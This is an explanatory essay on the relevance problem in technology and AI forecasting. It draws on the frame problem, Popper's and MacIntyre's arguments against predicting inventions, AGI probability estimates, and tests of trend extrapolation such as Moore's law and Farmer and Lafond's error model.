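# Forecasting technology and AI when the developments that will matter cannot be foreseen

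## What the relevance problem is and where it enters a technology forecast

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and techniques will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. Governments use it to plan research and defence, and companies use it to decide what to build. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, fit curves to past measurements, and build models of costs and computing power. Whichever method they use, they must first choose what to look at. The relevance problem is the difficulty of deciding which of indefinitely many facts or trends bear on a question when nobody can examine them all.

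When the subject is familiar, forecasters barely notice that they are choosing which factors to consider. Someone forecasting next year's wheat harvest looks at rainfall, planted acreage and the price of fertiliser because many past harvests have shown that these matter. A technology without precedent has no such record. The development that decides the outcome may seem like a curiosity when the forecast is made, or nobody may have thought of it yet.

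### The frame problem

Philosophers know a close relative of this difficulty as the frame problem, which began as a technical problem in artificial intelligence (AI). In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could work out what its own actions would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty they met with a program that has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If the program paints a box blue and then moves it to the garden, it cannot infer that the box is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour, another stating that painting it doesn't change its position,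 and so on. For M actions and N properties this takes almost M × N axioms, so even a world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs nearly 100,000 axioms, each stating that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged.

Logicians have more or less solved that narrow version by formalising a default, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The wider version, which interests philosophers, has been harder to solve.

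The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the relevance problem with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes too. The robot had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon, but did not infer that pulling the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that deduces all the consequences of a plan before acting. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot labels consequences as relevant or irrelevant, but it is still adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore when the bomb goes off again. In Dennett's words, the designers need a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". The system must do this without first checking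 everything to see what it can ignore.

Better probabilities would not have helped. Dennett imagines the second robot with perfect knowledge of the odds: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. Only the last of these matters, and the robot still has to pick it out from the rest. Much the same is true of human forecasters. A forecaster might be perfectly calibrated, so that the events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and still never consider the question that mattered most. One writer argued in 2026 that forecasting begins only after somebody has decided what is relevant.

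There are also possibilities that nobody has thought to list. Dennett borrows a puzzle from McCarthy in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two. An annoying solver proposes walking to a bridge upstream. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. When given the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. However many possibilities the puzzle-setter excludes, the solver can think of another, and McCarthy doubted that anyone could take seriously the idea of a probability that there is a bridge, given the puzzle.

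The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can't mark off the relevant facts in advance and search only those, because anything could be relevant to anything, given suitable background beliefs, just as any observation might turn out to bear on a scientific theory. Relevance also depends on the purpose. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but that a patch of shelf is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer who writes rules for each context also needs rules for recognising the context, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to an infinite regress.

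### How people get by without solving it

People still manage everyday tasks such as making tea, and to see how, it helps to separate two questions that Fodor tended to conflate. The first, which philosophers call the epistemological relevance problem, is how a reasoner could know what is really relevant, with some assurance of having missed nothing. There is a good case that humans do not solve this problem at all. The fall of objects on earth was relevant to the motion of the planets long before Newton showed that it was, and even a very clever earlier thinker could not simply have seen the connection. The second question is how a reasoner finds useful information quickly, most of the time. People do this tolerably well because they store what they know in an organised form, which allows quick rules of thumb to work where they would fail if the knowledge were disorganised.

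In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) reject Fodor's view that rational belief requires all the relevant evidence available. They answer that nobody has ever met that standard or would want to. They give the example of a cook who serves veal to a grandmother who likes Italian food, forgetting that she once complained about the quality of the veal. The choice was reasonable even though the cook didn't use all the relevant evidence. In their account, people weigh how much a piece of information would affect their beliefs against the effort of processing it. To someone holding a lottery ticket, "You have won $500" is more relevant than "you have won $10, $500 or $1,000", which has less effect. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent riddle about the square root of 2207, which takes more effort to process. People start with whatever comes easily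 to mind and continue as long as the effect is worth the effort.

I find no reason to doubt this as a description of dinner.

Sperber and Wilson concede that a mind that works this way will give up too early on some lines of thought with great hidden potential, and those are the lines a technology forecaster most needs. Everyday planners have a second safeguard. Dennett suggests that people seldom paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did and because they look up often while painting. A forecaster writing about an unprecedented technology seven years ahead has few such stories, and a published forecast doesn't change unless somebody revises it.

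### Trends, forecasts and scenarios

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) restates the frame problem as the impossibility of examining every potentially relevant sequence of events. Forecasters face nearly the same problem. The US National Academies divide technology forecasting into three actions: framing the problem and defining the desired outcome, gathering and analysing data, and interpreting the results. The relevance problem enters during framing, before anyone has collected data, and whatever forecasters leave out at that stage will probably stay out of the forecast.

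Choosing what to forecast already determines much of which developments are relevant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey of the field that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, distinguishes when an AI capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and when it measurably affects society. The gaps can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. The speed at which firms reorganise therefore matters to a forecast of wages, but not to a forecast of when a capability will first exist.

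Most of the data are trends, or series of measurements over time. An input trend measures what goes into a technology, such as spending or the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. A capability trend measures what the technology can do. The usual example is scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Trend extrapolation continues either kind of series into the future. Inputs are comparatively easy to observe, but Sarma and colleagues note that the level of input does not determine the level of capability. Anyone who forecasts capability from computing power therefore needs a further assumption to connect the two.

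Extrapolation assumes that growth will continue as before unless there is evidence to the contrary, much as the logicians' law of inertia assumes that most things stay the same. Fodor's objection to that law also applies to extrapolation. He calls any particle a "fridgeon" if it exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe, and "most things stay the same" holds only if we have already picked sensible properties to count. Similarly, "the trend will continue" is useful advice only if we have already picked a series worth extrapolating. Sperber and Wilson reply that nothing further follows from being a fridgeon, whereas a good deal follows from food being refrigerated. This gives a rough test of whether a trend is worth extrapolating, which is whether much else follows from it, but applying the test takes some theory of how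 the trend causes anything else.

A forecast puts a date or a probability on an outcome. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. A scenario coherently describes one way the future could go, and its writer does not claim that it is the most likely one. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts of advanced AI similarly.

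### Three errors

Suppose a ministry asks a forecaster in 2019 what AI will do in 2026. She has time to follow perhaps ten data series. Her candidates include computing power, research spending, image recognition scores, victories at board games, test miles by driverless cars, the price of robot arms, and how accurately programs predict the next word of a text. She can go wrong in three ways.

She can misjudge the size of a known trend. For example, she may be right to track computing power but wrong to expect its growth to slow. Real forecasters have made this kind of error while tracking the right variables. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted progress on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they guessed too low,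 did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and still did better than the experts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when developers could afford enough computation to match an anchor such as the human brain. It gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency then both grew faster than Cotra had assumed.

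Our forecaster can also misjudge whether a known trend bears on the outcome. She knows that programs are getting better at predicting the next word, but she dismisses this as relevant only to autocomplete and translation. Even if her figures for the trend are flawless, she has no reason to connect it with writing software or answering legal questions. The best-known evidence for a regular link between computing power and the performance of language models, a paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, came out only in January 2020.

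Or she may never think of the development. She might not consider, for example, that the public could take to a single general-purpose program and type requests to it in ordinary language, as people did with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. She would then have given this development no probability, high or low. Such unawareness is specific to a person and a time, and a colleague may have thought of the same development. Not every unimagined event matters. A forecaster in 2019 missed little by not foreseeing Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents that attracted wide attention in January 2026 until security researchers found that people were directing most of the activity.

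The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better data and wider error bars help when a forecast gets the size of a trend wrong. A wrongly dismissed trend calls for a better account of causes, or at least a second look at what was dismissed. Further work on the trends already listed will not reveal a development that nobody considered. In practice the cases are hard to separate. Faster growth in efficiency looks like an error of size in Cotra's model, but particular techniques produced that growth, and she could hardly have named some of them in 2020. When an old forecast contains an error of omission, a failure to mention something that turned out to matter, a reader often cannot tell whether its author dismissed the development or never thought of it.

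The term "relevance problem" comes from the philosophy of mind. Its use in forecasting is recent and informal, and most people in the field use other terms. Some refer to unknown unknowns. Economists and decision theorists have formal models of what they call unawareness. Policy analysts use "deep uncertainty" to mean that people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. These terms overlap but are not equivalent. The next-word series that our forecaster crossed off was not an unknown unknown, because she had the figures, and people can be deeply uncertain about the probability of an event they are all aware of.

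There are four common responses to the problem. Some people argue that foreseeing an invention in effect means having already made it, so forecasts that depend on future inventions fail in principle. Some forecasters disagree, holding that aggregate trends stay steady through a series of unforeseen inventions and can be projected without knowing what those inventions will be. Others still assign probabilities to the possibilities they can list, but reserve some for a catch-all hypothesis that none of these is true. Planners who distrust all such numbers instead consider a wide range of scenarios and look for plans that do acceptably in most of them.

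## The case that inventions cannot be foreseen

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that new knowledge makes forecasting fail. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argued against what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover laws of historical development and use them to predict the future. Marxists, for example, held that the laws of economics would bring worse and worse crises until socialism replaced capitalism. Popper had worked out most of the book by 1935, and he admitted in the 1957 preface that it had only shown historicism to be a poor method. He then offered a refutation in five short steps.

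### Popper's argument

Popper argues that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history. He also concludes that no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics is possible, and that historicists are therefore attempting the impossible.

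Few people would dispute the first premise, especially about technology. The inference is less secure, because knowledge influences history without determining all of it. For example, everyone who will turn 60 in 2060 is already alive, so no discovery can increase their number. Popper accepted this. He allowed that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he restricted his conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge affects. This leaves economists plenty to predict, but it leaves much less for a technology forecaster, because new knowledge is a large part of what she is trying to forecast. She can still say something about how existing techniques will spread, which may take decades, as it did with electricity in factories.

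The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Popper thought this premise convincing in itself, writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates the point with the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, it would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

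Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. A professor could likewise tell his students that they cannot know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this would not show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's definition leaves open whether people today can make good predictions about what their successors will accept as knowledge. The article grants that past discoveries surprised people and that future ones probably will too, but this is a conjecture from experience rather than the logical proof Popper claimed to have.

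The objection seems right. For example, in 1964 Peter Higgs and others proposed a particle that nobody had observed. Physicists did not know that it existed until they detected it in 2012, but they had already described it well enough to build an accelerator partly to look for it. A discovery needs both an idea and evidence for it, and the idea can come decades before the evidence.

Popper had a better defence in a separate argument, published in *The Open Universe* (1982), which he said proved that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine predicting its own next result must go through the computation that produces the result, so the prediction arrives no earlier than the result. Popper extended this to societies of predictors by treating each society as one large machine. The proof doesn't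 depend on how anyone defines future knowledge. It does allow predictions by an outsider who knows more or computes faster. For example, a laboratory can sometimes guess what a rival will discover next year because it made the same discovery last year. Nobody is outside humanity as a whole, so the proof does apply to discoveries that are new to everyone. But it rules out only a complete scientific prediction of results, and forecasters usually aim for much less.

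### The wheel, and questions nobody can ask yet

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) that is about what people can conceive, so the Higgs particle is less of a problem for it. In his example, a man in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and if the concept is radically new, saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

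In the earlier *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre made the broader claim that attempts at scientific explanation in the social sciences must fail, because such explanation requires a kind of predictability that the things they study do not have. Morrison's *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972) rejected this position, which would leave no room for any social science. The philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of MacIntyre's position but gave a different reason for the difficulty. In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), he argued that many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of what they are doing help to make the events what they are. If Taylor is right, a forecaster could have the complete design of a machine and still not foresee what people will think it is for.

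The wheel is an unusually good example for MacIntyre's argument, because a description of a wheel tells a competent carpenter most of what he needs to make one. Other inventions are made in stages. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom absorbs one neutron and releases more than one. He applied for a patent the next year without knowing which element would do this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942. MacIntyre could fairly say that Szilard invented the chain reaction by describing it, but the description also let Szilard anticipate a later invention, the reactor, before he knew which material would make it work.

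The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that we cannot foresee even the questions future scientists will ask, let alone their answers. The ancients could not have asked whether a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they lacked the concepts. If someone had told them the half-life of californium, they would not have understood. Rescher added that we cannot even estimate how much we are missing, because nobody knows how much there is to know. A geologist, by contrast, can estimate how much gold remains undiscovered because she knows the size of the earth.

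This is the hardest form of the relevance problem. A forecaster who lists today's open questions and estimates when researchers will answer each one may leave out the question that matters. But Rescher was writing about natural science, and the aims of technology are more stable than the questions of science. People wanted to move heavy loads with less effort long before anyone thought of an axle. They also wanted cheaper light and fewer deaths from infection, and a forecaster can describe progress towards such aims in existing terms. But some measures of progress are themselves new. Nobody in 1900 could have forecast how many floating-point operations a computer would perform per second.

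### What a forecaster can still predict

Popper and MacIntyre have a strong case that we cannot predict what an invention will consist of. Their case is much weaker against predictions of whether one will come, when it will come or how well it will perform.

Mises Wire mentions that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They could specify what it would do and see that people would want it, which was enough to predict its arrival, though not to prove it. Predicting the date of an invention is harder. If the remaining work requires an idea that nobody has had, the forecaster can't schedule the tasks and must rely on how long comparable problems have taken. This justifies a wide range of dates, but it does not make every date equally likely. An airline can also forecast performance, expecting the next generation of engines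 to burn less fuel without knowing what the engineers will change. Some forecasters hold that many measured trends can be continued in this way without knowing their causes.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on this distinction in 1983, when he predicted the "Singularity", a point at which machines of superhuman intelligence would change human life beyond recognition. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Vinge was more certain that the Singularity would come than of the technical processes that would bring it about, which he thought were unpredictable for the time being and also unimportant. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later called the Singularity humanity's "destiny". In *Historical Laws*, his 1959 discussion of Popper's book, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse had complained that he often could not identify who had held the theories Popper was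 attacking. Kurzweil is a later example of someone who held such a theory, and the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has charged him and others with unscientific historicism.

The charge is fair against anyone who calls a technological future inevitable, but it has less force against people who call it likely, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did, provided that current trends continue and superhuman machine intelligence is feasible. Some sceptics reject long-range forecasts of either kind. Fisher and Severini place the philosopher Margaret Boden in this group and note that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years. Popper's argument gives such sceptics a reason to prefer short horizons, since fewer unforeseen discoveries can arrive in ten years than in fifty, but it does not establish how short the horizon should be.

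A forecast that doesn't require foreseeing how any invention will work escapes Popper's argument, but it can still be wrong. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology in general and then to thought. In 1909 he expected the rate of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The forecaster Theodore Modis erred in the other direction. In 2005 he fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption that levelled off at about 72% of the population, a figure he offered as a rough notion. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising.

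### Detail against security

Rescher also described a trade-off between precision and certainty that applies to all estimates. A person who guesses that a tree is 25 feet tall may well be wrong. She can be fairly sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. The same holds for forecasts as a matter of logic. If forecast A makes every claim in forecast B and adds another, A cannot be more probable than B.

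Television is an example of this in technology. Suppose someone in 1900 had made three forecasts for 1950, each adding to the one before.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| People will watch distant events as they happen. | Correct. |
| They will do so at home, on sets that receive pictures by radio. | Correct. The BBC began a regular service in 1936. |
| The sets will build up each picture with a spinning disc full of holes. | Wrong. Early sets worked this way, but electronic tubes had replaced the discs by the late 1930s. |

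A forecaster in 1900 who tried to describe how television would work would reasonably have chosen the spinning disc, the only well-known design. Paul Nipkow had patented it in 1884, and the engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton did not propose electronic tubes for both the camera and the receiver until 1908.

The safest forecast in the table would have been almost useless to a manufacturer, who needed to know which parts to make. A government deciding how to share out radio frequencies needed only the middle forecast. A forecaster should therefore ask who will use her forecast, and give no more detail than that person's decision requires. She then has fewer developments to get right. This approach will not help the manufacturer, whose decision depends on the kind of detail that Popper and MacIntyre thought impossible to foresee.

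Rescher also claimed that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is, because unpredictability is part of what makes it important. This is plausible in science, where people admire a theory partly for overturning what they believed, but less so in technology, where importance depends mainly on effects. Cheap electric light, for example, would have changed people's evenings whether or not anyone had predicted it.

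### Unseen routes and unseen obstacles

In about 1930 the physicist Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, dismissed speculation about atomic bombs, considering it highly improbable that there was any appreciable subatomic energy to tap. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, Szilard thought of the chain reaction a year later, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. Millikan could not have evaluated the possibility of a neutron chain reaction, because nobody had yet discovered the neutron.

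The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in his essay *Technology Forecasting* that a technology needs only one route that works, so ruling out the obvious design does little to show that it won't arrive. He says pessimists tend to imagine one way in which a technology might come about, find a flaw in it and dismiss the technology altogether.

Optimists have the opposite problem, because a route fails if any necessary part fails. In August 2016 Ford announced that by 2021 it would be producing cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride-hailing services. It produced no such cars, and in 2022 it wound down Argo AI, the company it had been funding to develop the software. Cars that drove well on ordinary roads still had to handle a huge variety of rare situations, each of which might require its own work. Some people had foreseen this obstacle, so forecasters can differ in which obstacles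 they see.

A well-known pessimistic estimate shows how much depends on what a forecaster has left off the list. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. They set a demanding standard, under which such systems would have to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. They named ten things that would have to go right and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had. Finding the algorithms got 60%, for example, and getting the running costs low enough got 16%. The others ranged from building cheap robots to avoiding a war over Taiwan. Multiplied together, the estimates give

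0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that a product of ten probabilities will nearly always be small, and they asked whether they had overlooked parallel routes. They answered that their steps were general and assumed no particular algorithm. They had also allowed for great uncertainty about computing needs, with a 20% chance that AGI would require over 10,000 times more or less computation than their estimate for the human brain. This is a reasonable reply about surprises within a step, but it does not address a surprise that makes a step unnecessary. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AGI of this kind arrives by a route the ten steps do not describe. The total rises sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.4%, although none of the ten estimates has changed, and most of the new total comes from a probability that nobody estimated.

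The same arithmetic can give an optimist too high an estimate. If she thinks three steps remain and gives each a 90% chance, her estimate for all three is 73%. If there are two more steps she hasn't thought of, each with a 70% chance, the correct figure is 36%.

Unforeseen routes and obstacles are therefore a reason to distrust estimates very close to 0% or 100%, but they don't justify settling on 50%, because they may not balance out. The estimate for 2043 is still untested, and 17 years remain.

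### Probabilities of catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended this kind of doubt from inventions to disasters. They considered estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and argued that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on such an estimate unless somebody can justify the estimate to those who disagree. They examined three ways of justifying one.

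A forecaster can count similar cases, as a car insurer does, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. She can also calculate from an established theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI systems that nobody has built. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to Popper here, since such a theory would require knowledge of inventions still to come. That leaves personal judgement, and they regard the resulting figures as guesses with a false air of precision. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. The two groups did not converge, despite months of discussion and incentives to persuade one another.

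A good record on ordinary questions does little to settle a disagreement about unlikely disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each disaster in a class a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. Even if the 1% figure is right, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent cases will pass without a disaster. That chance falls to 5% with about 300 cases, and no such series exists for human extinction.

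The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs forecasting contests, had defended these numbers a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that a probability is a convenient way to state a belief and does not imply any particular amount of evidence. Someone who refuses to give a number will use a word such as "unlikely" instead, which conveys less. He added that some people have good records of forecasting one-off political and technological events, for which there is no obvious set of past cases to count either. This is a good defence of stating the numbers, but a weaker one of basing a law on the difference between 3% and 0.38%, because the forecasters' records come from questions with much shorter horizons and less extreme odds.

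Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not show that the risk is low. If the argument is right, an estimate of 0.38% is as unjustified as one of 3%, and a government that does nothing because it considers the risk negligible is also relying on an unsupported estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as making society more resilient.

In 2021, Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without known outcomes. Forecasters earn rewards for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. On questions with known answers, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. It gives people a reason to think carefully about events they will never see resolved. However, it cannot correct an oversight both groups share, because a forecaster gains nothing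 by raising a danger she does not expect the other group to consider.

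## The case that steady trends hold despite unforeseen inventions

People who forecast from trends can accept most of Popper's argument, because they do not try to describe the inventions to come. The cost or performance of a technology usually reflects many inventions, and their combined effect may change more regularly than the effect of any one of them. A fire insurer relies on the same regularity when it estimates how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones.

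The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years gives 109 billion by 2022, and the H100, an AI chip Nvidia released that year, had 80 billion. The extrapolation is 36% too high, over a period in which the number of transistors on a chip rose about 35 million times.

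Moore could not have listed in advance the inventions that kept his trend going. Chipmakers learned to print finer circuits by shining light through a film of water, and later by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser to make extreme ultraviolet light. Surprises like these produced the past trend, so a forecaster who extends it is already counting on more of them. In every earlier decade, the trend also depended on ideas nobody had had yet, so that dependence is not a reason to lower her projection. Nor is a promising laboratory result a reason to raise it, because such results also helped produce the trend.

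Moore's law is a biased example, though, because it is famous for having held. Chipmakers also treated it as a target, planned with their suppliers to meet it and hired more and more researchers to keep up, so some of the steadiness came from deliberate efforts to continue the trend. A fair test needs many technologies, most of them without a famous law.

### Forewarning of an unfamiliar future

Extrapolating a transistor count predicts only how many transistors there will be, but forecasters often want to know whether life will be different. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky argues that people can sometimes use a steady trend to anticipate a future unlike anything in the present. Water at 150°F (66°C) has no bubbles, but someone who has watched it warm from 70°F and knows it boils at 212°F can expect bubbles soon.

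His main real-world example is COVID-19. In January 2020 there were few cases and most people did not see an emergency, but cases were growing exponentially, and some people worked out from this that hospitals might overflow. If 500 cases double every four days, there are about half a million after forty days. Climate scientists also forecast from an underlying trend. They project greenhouse gas emissions and calculate the resulting temperatures, which gives a much hotter 2100 than extending the temperature record would.

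In all these cases somebody knew, at least roughly, how the measured quantity leads to the outcome. Cooks know the boiling point, and doctors had early estimates of how many patients would need a bed. Without the boiling point, thermometer readings show only that the water is getting hotter. AI developers can measure their computing power, but there was no agreed amount at which AI would become able to do scientific research. Cotra tried to estimate that amount by comparison with the human brain. A forecaster who follows Karnofsky therefore has to find a threshold as well as a steady trend, and the threshold may be harder to find.

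Karnofsky distrusts forecasts that extrapolate from how impressive AI systems are. He says extrapolation would be convenient if AI passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on at regular intervals until it did work worthy of a Nobel Prize, but actual progress hasn't followed that order. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet telling photographs of dogs from photographs of cats was still a worthwhile challenge in 2013. AI might also match the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it would pass the fourth-grade exam only shortly before it did Nobel-worthy work. Karnofsky adds that even a child's progress would be hard to extrapolate if we didn't already know how people grow up.

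Karnofsky's other reason is that experts disagree about how important new results are. He often heard one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it minor. Surveys average these disagreements but don't resolve them. In a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. Researchers asked instead when all occupations would be fully automatable gave a median of about 2138. The two events ought to come close together, so Karnofsky concludes that the respondents had not thought very hard.

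This is a good reason not to extrapolate from impressions, but it applies less to measures with a fixed scale, such as benchmarks and time horizons. A later section examines the record of these measures.

### How far a trend should stray

Even a reliable trend is never exact, and a forecast is much more useful if it comes with an estimate of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out such an estimate from a simple model, a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes as follows:

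y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. Because y is a logarithm, a constant drift means a constant percentage change. The same equation works for performance, with the drift positive instead of negative. The shocks last, so if a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels this year, the model starts next year from the higher price. Forecasters who fit a straight line through the logarithms assume instead that the price will return to the line.

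Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends the average τ years ahead. She can then be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, each with variance K², which adds up to K²τ. Her estimate of the drift is also off, since it is an average of m noisy changes and has variance K²/m. She applies that same mistaken drift in every future year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

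variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Suppose K is 0.2, so that a typical shock is about 20% of the cost, and she has ten past changes to work from.

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the estimated drift | Total | One standard deviation, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 4.7 |

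The last column comes from taking the square root of the total and undoing the logarithm. At five years, the true cost has about a two-in-three chance of lying between the forecast divided by 1.7 and the forecast multiplied by 1.7. At twenty years the factor is 4.7, and most of the uncertainty is about the trend itself. A longer record reduces that uncertainty, so with thirty past changes instead of ten, the twenty-year factor falls to 3.2.

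An error of 4.7 times in either direction should be judged against the size of the change being forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. On their fitted line, a K of 0.2 corresponds to a cost that falls by about 21% a year, or 114-fold in twenty years. With an error of one standard deviation, the fall would still be between 24-fold and about 540-fold. A forecast with that range is very useful to a government that wants to know whether a technology will stay expensive, though not to a company signing a twenty-year contract at a fixed price.

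### The test on past data

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, most of them from a Santa Fe Institute database, and chose them mainly because data existed. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included transistors, milk, Japanese beer and DNA sequencing, although the database classes 39 of the 53 as chemicals. They then tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date without using later data. For each possible year in each series, they estimated the drift from only the five most recent changes and forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

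The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks in consecutive years tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added a term that carries part of each year's shock into the next. With its strength set at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones. In the worked example, this correction raises the factor from 1.7 to about 2.0 at five years and from 4.7 to about 8 at twenty.

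Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors. Estimates from the individual series were much lower, around 0.25, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. Still, choosing one number to fit thousands of forecasts at twenty horizons is a modest adjustment. They also found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the sixteen yearly changes they tried. If rates of progress often shifted, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

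The choice of technologies is a more serious weakness. Farmer and Lafond judged which costs had fallen by looking at each whole series, including the years they then tested their forecasts on. They dropped thirteen technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. A forecaster at the start of the nuclear industry could not have known to exclude it. Many of the chemical series also come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the oil shock of 1973. The test is good evidence that technologies that improve over the long run do so at a fairly steady rate, but weaker evidence that a new technology with a few good years behind it will improve over the long run.

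The main alternative to extrapolating past trends over time is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. This is expected while production grows exponentially, because time and production are then nearly interchangeable as predictors. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

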